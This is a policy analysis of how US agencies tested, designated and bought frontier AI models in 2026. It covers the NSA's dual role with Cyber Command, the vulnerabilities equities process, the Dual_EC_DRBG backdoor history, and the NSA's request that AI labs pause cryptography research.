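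Accounts of the document's contents therefore come from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings, and different outlets may have spoken to the same people. The accounts agree on the main points. A covered frontier model had closed weights, "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but the document did not define the last two terms. Under the document, companies should submit models that were close to release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single office, would review them.

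During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. Limiting their access would hinder a company that uses its newest model to build the next one, but it would also address the risk from a developer's internal use of a model, which reviews before public release tend to miss.

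The framework exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the executive order had not. The exemption spared American open-model developers a delay, but Nolan reports that some worried customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. It also meant that the government lost the chance to examine American open models before release, when finding a problem could still prevent copies from spreading. The Chinese open models that most concerned Washington were exempt too, but this was a smaller loss because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review, and CAISI can download an open model and test it without asking.

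A day after the meeting, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. The framework was evidently still changing, which officials gave as one reason for keeping it private. That reason is weak, because agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them. Companies also cannot sensibly volunteer to follow rules they have not seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" at all (Fortune, 2026).

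Shared reviews did not end the competition for access. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and was playing a key part in the voluntary programme, but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Transformer had reported in July that CAISI was also expected to play a "crucial" role. A shared review could accommodate both roles, but outsiders could not tell which agency's opinion would prevail if they disagreed.

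### From the September divisions to an intelligence-led task force

By September the most visible rivalry was between Commerce and Kratsios's White House science office. Both helped run a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where Kratsios led one day and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the next. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) quotes a source who dismissed the science office as "thinkers" without Commerce's legal powers. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

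A conference programme is weak evidence of a policy struggle. Curi's report matters more for showing that officials were still debating whether to create an AI body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Sacks opposed any new regulator. If officials had adopted the idea, the new body might have taken the leading role instead of CAISI or the NSA.

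On 4 October Trump instead announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump gave it a wide range of groups to consult, from AI companies and infrastructure providers to consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observed that Clayton's appointment put an intelligence chief in charge of discussions on domestic technology and economic policy.

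Chairing the task force does not put Clayton in charge of a testing laboratory, and announcing it did not amend the executive order. ONCD, which had wanted the testing centre in his office, has therefore gained less than it appears to have. In mid-October the group was focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and Clayton was getting mostly good reviews in Washington (Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*).

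Clayton's reputation may explain Trump's choice better than the office does. ONCD made its proposal in May, before Clayton became intelligence director, so the case for using the office did not depend on Clayton. But the office's mission does less to explain the wider economic brief, and Clayton had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. If AI policy moves elsewhere when Clayton leaves, that will suggest Trump chose the person rather than the office.

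As of early December 2026, no public decision seems to have settled which office leads the testing of frontier models. The August framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An undated version of the testing centre's web page, which in places calls it CAISSI, describes the centre as continuing to work with defence and intelligence agencies on evaluations. The NIST page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If CAISI published that assessment after June, the halt either was temporary or did not apply to foreign models.

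### Technical depth, secrecy and trust

The NSA's staff know more than almost anyone in government about breaking into computer systems, so they are well placed to judge whether a model can do it. They also have classified information about what foreign attackers can already do. Without it, a tester might not be able to tell a model that only repeats known attacks from a more alarming one that gives a weak attacker the abilities of a strong one.

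Good tests also need some secrecy. If developers know the questions, they may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score will no longer measure what it did before. Test tasks might also contain flaws that nobody has fixed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who criticised the August framework, accepted in The Daily Signal that there could be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw none for hiding how the programme works. This seems right, because a developer can learn whom to call and how long a review takes without seeing any test questions.

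The NSA's expertise is a good reason to give it a large part in testing, but not enough reason to give it the final say. CAISI can already test in classified settings, and Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with it on evaluations. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Skill in hacking also doesn't help with every danger. If the next worrying model helps design a pathogen, the NSA will have no obvious advantage over biologists elsewhere in the government.

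The best argument for Commerce was that voluntary testing depends on trust. Developers hand over a valuable, secret model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, and can stop doing so at any time. OpenAI publicly favoured a civilian evaluator and a more central role for CAISI, which gives the argument some support. But developers may have other reasons for preferring a small agency with no power over them, so their testimony should carry slightly less weight.

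The events of August are the best available test of Commerce's prediction that companies would withdraw. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the new arrangement, although the NSA had a central role in it. This is only weak evidence against the prediction. Commerce had lifted the order that took Anthropic's best models offline only five weeks earlier, so the companies may have agreed out of fear. Agreeing to a procedure is also easier than handing over an unreleased model, and the government has not disclosed which companies have handed one over.

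Accountability is a separate reason to prefer a civilian body. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, argued that this oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in O'Brien's report that the NSA director could use the role's discretion against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic. The worry was plausible because the NSA belongs to the department that had excluded Anthropic. The NSA also both exploits and repairs software flaws, so it has its own reasons to keep some findings secret.

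Calling a model "covered" carries no penalty under the order, so the harm Londoño warns of would have to come indirectly, for example if officials steered early access towards friendlier companies or if customers came to treat a completed review as a requirement. The harshest action against a model that year came from Commerce, the civilian department that houses CAISI. Civilian control therefore does not guarantee restraint, and being in a civilian department did not protect CAISI from the White House either.

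That is an argument for giving the tester legal protection wherever it is housed. June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and permit a study of moving it. According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a more ambitious draft by Trahan and another member would authorise $100 million. Neither funding increase would oblige anyone to act on CAISI's findings. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though it had tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown.

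Some lawmakers considered a third option besides Commerce and an intelligence agency, which was to move the centre to the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have classified facilities and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They worried that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth may conflict with finding fault in a profitable industry's products. The Energy Department could provide secrecy without putting the centre inside an intelligence agency, although it has less experience than the NSA in attacking computer networks.

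### What a developer faced

By late summer a developer with a powerful closed model could be dealing with all the offices in this table.

| Office | Its part in testing or release | Source of its role | Could it compel the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests before and after release | Agreement with the developer | No |
| NSA director | Decides whether the model is covered | Executive order | No |
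| Treasury | Helps lead the framework; runs the clearinghouse for flaws | Executive order | No |
| CISA | Helps lead the framework; helps others get access | Executive order | No |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Joint attack exercises and help with security | Presidential memorandum | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Can require a licence for foreign access | Export control law | Yes |

The agencies involved in testing could not stop a release under these arrangements, and the bureau could impose a restriction without consulting most of them. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with CAISI and the NSA and still receive an order from another office, much as Commerce's own testing had reportedly found no significant concerns with Fable 5 before the June letter. The executive order does not make one agency's favorable result binding on the others.

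Another edition of Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a further channel, the joint attack exercises. Under a programme due by October, as set out in the June memorandum, AI companies and national security agencies would share threat intelligence and test models together. The programme was separate from the voluntary framework, although some of the same engineers would probably have to support both.

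As with the Navy's Polaris teams, adding a second tester raises the chance that at least one notices a dangerous ability, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If five offices each wrongly object to 10 percent of harmless models, independently of one another, at least one will object to about 41 percent of them (1 − 0.9⁵). When any objection can delay a release, developers have good reason to ask how the government resolves disagreements between its testers.

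A state with one set of aims might still have used both laboratories, and it would have kept some of the questions secret. But it would have given developers one office to contact and told them whose judgment was final. CAISI already had that role on paper, and the government could have let it pass models to the NSA's specialists without making it the judge of them.

Large companies knew some of the people involved and had seen the framework, but they could not take a copy away because officials did not let anyone at the August briefing scan or photograph it. Smaller firms knew less. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer because they did not know what they would be volunteering for.

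In May an industry source told Axios that companies needed clarity before the next breakthrough and did not want to reinvent the process each time. In September one source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summed up the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The sources still did not know exactly which models counted, who would review them or how to approach the government.

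## One commander for the NSA and Cyber Command

A developer that finds the right office may still face an official with several jobs. General Joshua Rudd, who as director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, also heads US Cyber Command, which has a different mission. This arrangement is known as a dual-hatted command. The NSA itself both intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so Rudd has several reasons to care about a frontier model, which can conflict.

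### How one officer came to hold both posts

In 2008 a computer worm spread through the Pentagon's classified networks, apparently from an infected flash drive. The clean-up helped persuade Defense Secretary Robert Gates that the military needed a single command for its networks, and he ordered one in June 2009. Cyber Command opened in May 2010 under Keith Alexander, the NSA's director since 2005. It had few trained people, tools or networks of its own, so it was set up beside the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland, and relied on the agency's people, tools and networks.

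After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended giving the NSA and Cyber Command different heads and turning the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. Obama kept the existing arrangement. By December 2016 he favoured a split, but Congress had just made that harder.

Under section 1642 of the defence authorisation act for 2017, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must jointly certify that a split would not put Cyber Command's effectiveness at unacceptable risk. In the law's original form, they must also confirm that:

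- both organisations have the infrastructure they need
- the military has working systems for planning and commanding cyber operations
- its tools and weapons can achieve the effects it wants
- it can collect the intelligence and prepare the access that such operations require
- it can train staff, test tools and rehearse missions
- Cyber Command's operational teams are fully ready

These conditions mostly measure whether Cyber Command could manage alone, and none addresses whether one officer can fairly weigh the missions' competing demands while holding both posts. Either of the two required signers can also block a split. In December 2020, in the last weeks of President Trump's first term, acting Pentagon leaders proposed a quick split, but the chairman, General Mark Milley, had not certified it and the plan lapsed.

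In 2022 Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led a study of the dual-hat arrangement for the Biden administration. Rudd later told the Senate Intelligence Committee, in written answers before his confirmation, that he understood the study to have found that the arrangement was in the nation's best interest (*Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026).

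In April 2025 the administration fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, and his deputy at the NSA. Lieutenant General William Hartman then served as acting head of both organisations for almost a year, until the Senate confirmed Rudd by 71 votes to 29 (The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*). If each organisation had had its own head, dismissing one officer would have left only one without a permanent leader.

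Rudd took up both posts on 20 March 2026, according to INSA's biography, *GEN Joshua M Rudd USA*. In January he had told senators that his role was "to be objective" about the dual-hat arrangement (DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat*, 2026). The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 left the arrangement in place (Nextgov's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing*).

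### Speed against a second opinion

Rudd made the usual case for the dual hat in written answers. The two organisations work in the same foreign networks, often with the same tools, and a single leader can set priorities for both without waiting for them to negotiate. Rudd warned that a split could slow operations and pull intelligence priorities away from military needs. The argument is strongest during a conflict, when an opponent may close a route into a network within hours.

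In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported similar advantages and several drawbacks. Pentagon officials worried that the NSA might favour Cyber Command's requests over those of other commands, that military use might expose the NSA's tools, and that the job was too big for one person.

Intelligence collection and attack can compete for the same target. A spy wants to stay inside a network unnoticed for years, while an attack usually alerts the owner to the intrusion. In 2008 Saudi intelligence and the CIA were running a website to attract and monitor extremists. American commanders believed that fighters were using it to plan attacks on troops in Iraq, and wanted it shut down. The CIA objected that they would lose valuable intelligence. Military specialists at Fort Meade took the site down, accidentally disrupting more than 300 other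 servers, as Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post in 2010.

The CIA lost, but as a separate agency it could make its case to officials from other departments. Alexander already headed both the NSA and the military unit that carried out the attack, so if the NSA had been running the website, he could have settled much of the question inside his own headquarters. In the Predator dispute, rival agencies left memos that investigators could later compare. An officer choosing between two of his own missions has less need to write such a memo, and outsiders may never learn that there was a choice.

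Congress might notice a conflict, but it divides its oversight too. Rudd answered the Intelligence Committee's questions as the nominee for NSA director. In April he submitted the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) to the Senate Armed Services Committee as head of Cyber Command. When the Intelligence Committee asked which of his roles mattered most, he said all were equally important, which gave senators no idea how he would choose between them.

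The case for speed is much weaker for decisions about AI developers. Reviewing a model takes weeks, and a developer loses little if two officials spend an extra day disagreeing about it. But splitting the two posts would solve only part of the problem, because Rudd's successor at the NSA would still be responsible for both intelligence collection and defence.

### Five interests in one model

Rudd holds five roles that matter to a developer of frontier models. The table sets out what an official in each role would reasonably want and where the roles conflict.

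| Role | What it would want from a developer | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence user | Early access to the strongest models, few refusals, and secrecy about how analysts use them | Wants to keep software flaws that a defender wants fixed |
| Military operator | A model that works on isolated networks and that the developer cannot switch off | An attack may reveal access that intelligence officers want to keep hidden |
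| Defender of classified networks | Prompt reports of flaws, and models that are hard to subvert | Fixing a flaw at home also fixes it for foreign targets |
| Adviser to developers | Openness about thefts, weak points and staff | The adviser learns things an intelligence service could use |
| Designator of covered frontier models | Accurate test results and a version with fewer safeguards | A "covered" label can bring early access that the intelligence user wants |

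The intelligence user's interest is the most public. In the autumn, Defense One (2026) reported that an official expected analysts to soon use AI to assess scattered pieces of information much faster than they do now, when it can take days or weeks. When the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA could use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or borrow it to test classified networks. A company might agree to a test but refuse to hand over a copy.

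Officials outside the executive branch also support early access. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have it, but he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)).

The NSA's experimental use of Mythos served two of these roles at once. DiMolfetta, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency used the model to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. If those countries and the US military use the same software, a single search can find flaws that the US can both repair in its own networks and use to spy on theirs.

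Cyber Command can sometimes avoid depending on one developer. Its chief AI officer, General Reid Novotny, said in April that he was "zero percent concerned about politics" and wanted suppliers whose products work with many models (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). Such products would let the command switch models if the Pentagon had a dispute with a developer. But a new model may have different strengths and refuse different requests, so the command would have to repeat its tests.

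Rudd has to judge a model's abilities impartially when deciding whether to designate it, but designation may give his own analysts an early look at the model. He might therefore designate too many models. The incentive is modest because developers can decline the voluntary review, other offices advise on the decision, and every extra model takes up testers' time.

More seriously, the review may be less voluntary than the executive order promises. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. VandeHei names no models and gives no details of how officials did this, so the claim needs more support. If the claim is accurate, developers have been treating the agency's opinion as more than advice.

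### What the June memorandum adds

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gives the NSA more work with AI companies. According to the text in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the NSA director shares responsibility for most of these tasks with the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and, in several cases, the energy secretary:

- help plan secure computing facilities and a national security test range for AI, within 90 days
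- develop partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology, within 120 days
- start exchanges through which national security agencies can share data and models, within 120 days
- write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices, within 120 days
- submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, within 120 days

The NSA's AI Security Center runs its part of the company partnerships. Besides sharing threat intelligence and running joint attack exercises, the partners may work together on vetting staff and securing data centres. They are also meant to guard against distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. In a September advisory, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA accused China-based companies of distilling American developers' models on an industrial scale.

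Developers have good reason to want this help, because few private companies can defend themselves alone against a foreign intelligence service. But people who help secure a data centre also learn how somebody might break into it, and staff vetting reveals personal details about employees, many of them foreign. The NSA could keep its advisers apart from its intelligence collectors, but the memorandum does not require it to, so a developer should ask whether it does.

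The memorandum also tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their people depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This condition suits a military operator, who needs the model to keep working during a mission. A security adviser might well want developers to keep a way to shut down a stolen or misused copy. A developer could satisfy both the operator and the adviser by giving up control only over copies inside classified systems, but the government would then have to find and stop any misuse of those copies itself.

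Another provision requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence. The drafters evidently expected one part of the government might need a company another part was trying to drop.

Some of the NSA's work already combines its missions with Cyber Command's. Horizon describes a joint project on how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. A single commander helps because the two organisations can agree on one secure installation and share the cost of testing it.

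### One flaw, three answers

Suppose a developer lends the government an unreleased model for a 30-day review, and in the first week the model finds a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use to let employees log in from home. The flaw could let an outsider take over the system. The American military, many hospitals and a foreign defence ministry all run the software.

The defender would favour disclosure, so that the software's maker can fix the flaw before anyone uses it to attack a hospital. The intelligence user would favour secrecy, because the flaw offers a way into the ministry. The military operator would also want secrecy at first, but might later want to use the flaw in an attack, which could end the intelligence user's access. As designator, Rudd might favour restricting who receives a model that can find such flaws. As adviser, he might ask the developer to add safeguards.

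Restricting the model does nothing to fix the software, and other models may find the same flaw. The risk of waiting depends heavily on how often this happens. Before frontier models could do such work, researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of secretly held flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, put the rate at 15 to 20 percent. If the government keeps ten flaws secret and discoveries are independent, the chance that somebody else finds at least one within a year is

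1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁰ ≈ 44 percent at the lower rate, and 1 − (1 − 0.20)¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent at the highest.

Frontier models have probably raised these rates, because several developers can now search the same code with similarly capable tools. Secrets also leak. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when somebody stole its method of attack. Criminals and foreign states used the method in 2017, and one attack disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, after the NSA warned it about the flaw, but many organisations had not installed it.

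Some of this conflict would exist in any government, however united. Bureaucratic politics affects who makes the choice and whether anyone speaks for the hospitals.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies with competing interests decide together. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a central office. Other agencies have five working days to claim an interest and say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If they cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to an Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if it cannot reach consensus. A dissatisfied agency can appeal to the National Security Council.

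The board's members come from ten departments and agencies:

| Mainly economic, civilian or diplomatic | Mainly security, intelligence or law enforcement |
|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Treasury | Pentagon, including the NSA and Cyber Command |
| State | CIA |
| Commerce | Justice, including the FBI |
| Energy | Homeland Security |

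The division is rough. Energy also looks after nuclear weapons, for example, and Homeland Security contains CISA, which usually gains from disclosure. But some of the board members who learn of a flaw in hospital software have no use for it as a weapon. The board can also choose something between full disclosure and full secrecy, such as publishing advice that reduces the danger without revealing the flaw.

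The NSA runs the central office that receives submissions and keeps the records for this process. The charter lists the NSA's intelligence and defensive branches separately, which allows for disagreement between them, but both report to Rudd, as does Cyber Command. If Rudd settles disagreements among the three before they reach the board, the board may hear only one position.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers, and for some sensitive operations. It also applies only to flaws the government knows about, so a developer whose own staff find one can go straight to the software's maker. In the example, whether the board reviews a flaw may therefore depend on who sees the model's output first, the developer's engineers or the NSA's testers. A contract for a pre-release review should specify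 who may report the flaws the model finds.

The number of flaws is a newer problem. The government disclosed 39 in 2023, according to an unclassified summary, including ten that the board had first considered in earlier years. The summary did not give the number kept secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often it chooses disclosure. If AI models found 2,000 serious flaws in a month and agencies disagreed about 2 percent of them, the board would face 40 disputes at its next meeting, or 20 hours of work at half an hour each. The Treasury's new clearinghouse could take most of the uncontroversial cases if agencies send them there.

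The process also covers only flaws, not the models that find them. The board can decide whether to warn a software company about a flaw, but its charter gives it no say over whether to delay a model, restrict its users or ask its developer to stop a line of research.

### A standard with a possible trapdoor

Developers and cryptographers have a specific reason to worry when the NSA both gives security advice and collects intelligence. In 2006 the standards agency NIST approved four random number generators. The NSA had designed one of them, called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption keys are random numbers, so anybody who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the encrypted messages.

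The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding s copies of Q gives the point sQ, and adding s copies of P gives sP. At each step, the generator outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ and uses the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

Suppose somebody knows a number e such that P = eQ. From one output they can recover sQ after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which is quick for a computer. They then multiply by e:

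e × (sQ) = s × (eQ) = sP.

That gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict all its later output. Whoever chose the points P and Q could have chosen them in a way that revealed e. Anyone else would have to calculate e from P and Q, which is thought to be infeasible with ordinary computers.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possible trapdoor in 2007 but did not accuse the NSA of planting it. The generator was also far slower than its alternatives, so engineers had little reason to choose it, but the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used product. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. After press reports that September based on Snowden's documents, NIST advised against using the generator, and it dropped the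 generator from its guidance in 2014.

The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it knew e, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. In 2012 intruders altered Juniper Networks' firewall software, which used the generator, and replaced Q with a point of their own. This would have let them exploit a design that may have served American intelligence to read traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private.

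The NSA's advice to IBM on the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s is a reason not to assume the worst. Critics suspected that the agency had weakened part of the design. Years later, academics discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the suspicious part resisted it unusually well. But the NSA had also encouraged IBM to use a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. The agency's advice served both of its missions, and outsiders needed well over a decade to learn which part of the advice served which mission.

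NIST had relied on the NSA because the agency employed some of the world's best cryptographers. The Dual_EC_DRBG case suggests that outside experts need to be able to check such an agency's advice, which will be hard when its tests of AI models are secret.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

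The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Google also paused, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the story's sources said that Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

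On 2 December the NSA (2026) warned operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. A separate joint statement said that recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The two messages are compatible because replacing the cryptography in military equipment can take years, so operators may need to start before anyone can break it.

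The companies responded to the reports on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies planned to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

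The statement neither confirmed nor denied that the NSA had asked for a pause, but it reads like a polite objection to a long one. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also said they test these abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

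A defender could reasonably have asked for the pause. Publishing a method of attack would endanger anyone who had not yet replaced the vulnerable systems, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. The NSA also issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected, although an agency interested only in reading other people's messages would have had good reason to say nothing.

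The further restrictions the NSA is considering fit an intelligence user's interests better. Reuters' sources said these might include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limiting what commercial users can do, and giving the NSA a first look at any significant finding. A first look would help a defender prepare fixes, but it would also let an intelligence service use a weakness before anyone else knew of it. The rules would be easier to trust if they set a deadline for the NSA to bring each finding to the equities board. Under the 2017 charter, the NSA already takes charge of flaws in cryptography it has approved and must submit them to the equities process. None of the accounts of the request mentions the board.

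The pause also has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead if Chinese developers had kept working on cryptography at full speed. This estimate is rough at best, because a general lead in AI need not match the lead in one branch of mathematics. Some cryptographers from other countries might also lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

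Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed. Soghoian's point is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a few months of secrecy could still help if defenders use the time to replace vulnerable systems.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said decisions about who sees such work, and when, were the kind "the government correctly has decided they get to make". But the NSA was proposing the new rules, while the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

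## How civilian agencies buy frontier models

Most federal agencies deal with frontier developers only as customers. They neither test the models nor decide who may have them. President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but after Judge Lin blocked it on 26 March, each civilian agency could again choose for itself. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, placed an order for Claude in May. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) waited about two months for Mythos.

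### From interest to use

Suppose a benefits agency wants its caseworkers to use a new frontier model to summarise claims. It first needs money. Agencies start planning a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). If a developer announces a model in April 2026, new money for it will arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. An agency that wants the model sooner must use money it already has or apply to the Technology Modernization Fund. The General Services Administration (GSA) and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) run this fund, which has supported more than 60 projects across 34 agencies. Applicants must write detailed multi-year plans and usually must repay the award.

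The agency then needs a contract. It can sign its own, order through a reseller, buy under an agreement GSA has already negotiated, or use a model on GSA's shared platform, USAi. Some agencies can also use "other transaction" authority, which frees them from many normal purchasing rules. The Pentagon uses it by default for AI. Congress has extended it to a few civilian agencies, including Homeland Security, but many still lack it, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute. The institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wants every agency to have this authority.

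Even when the administration rewrote the common purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, each agency adopted the new text separately through a "class deviation", a formal departure from the published rules for a whole category of contracts. The Department of Commerce (2025) replaced 14 earlier memos with a single deviation that took effect on 15 January 2026. The Department of Defense's new rules for buying technology took effect on 1 February under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*.

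Security approval has two parts. FedRAMP, a programme based at GSA, vets cloud services for the whole government. The agency must then grant its own authorisation to operate, based on a security assessment at one point in time. A major change to the system usually requires a new assessment. This process suits software that changes slowly. If an agency had begun a three-month assessment of Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, the assessment would have finished four weeks after Mythos 5 came out.

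Finally, the agency's chief AI officer and other reviewers look at what the model will do. A model that recommends which claims to reject may need many more safeguards than one that summarises claims.

| Step | What the agency needs | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money it may lawfully spend on the model | Congress; OMB; the agency's budget office |
| Contract | Its own contract, a reseller order, a GSA agreement or a shared platform | The contracting officer; GSA, for its own agreements and platform; the reseller or developer |
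| Security | Approval of the cloud service and of the agency's own system | FedRAMP; the agency official who accepts the security risk |
| AI review | A decision on how risky the use is, and safeguards to match | The chief AI officer |
| Agency rules | Permission to use particular data | Privacy officials; the head of the office that holds the data |

Most of these refusals affect only one agency. GSA and FedRAMP are exceptions, because other agencies rely on their decisions.

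### What the White House budget office requires

Three OMB memos from 2025 guide how civilian agencies choose frontier models. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-26-04, issued in December, implements a presidential order against "ideological biases" in the models agencies buy.

The Trump administration's memos kept much of what the Biden administration had set up, including chief AI officers and public inventories of how agencies use AI, but changed the test for risky uses. Under Biden, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies now flag a use as "high-impact" if its output is "the principal basis" for such an outcome. For these uses, they must provide information on testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and ways to appeal. Appeals matter in cases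 such as Medicare's advance approval of treatments, where the Federation of American Scientists says the use of AI may make refusals harder for patients to understand and challenge.

Agencies decide for themselves whether a use meets OMB's high-impact test. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security applied the test differently in the 2025 inventories. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact. In the benefits example, an agency could call the model's recommendations advisory even if caseworkers accept nearly all of them.

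M-25-22 directs agencies to give vendors "clear and specific requirements", a phrase that a contractors' group later quoted to GSA. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that M-26-04 requires AI contractors to provide documentation and disclosures, and directs agencies to revise their own procurement policies. Having each agency make its own revisions could lead to different versions of the same policy.

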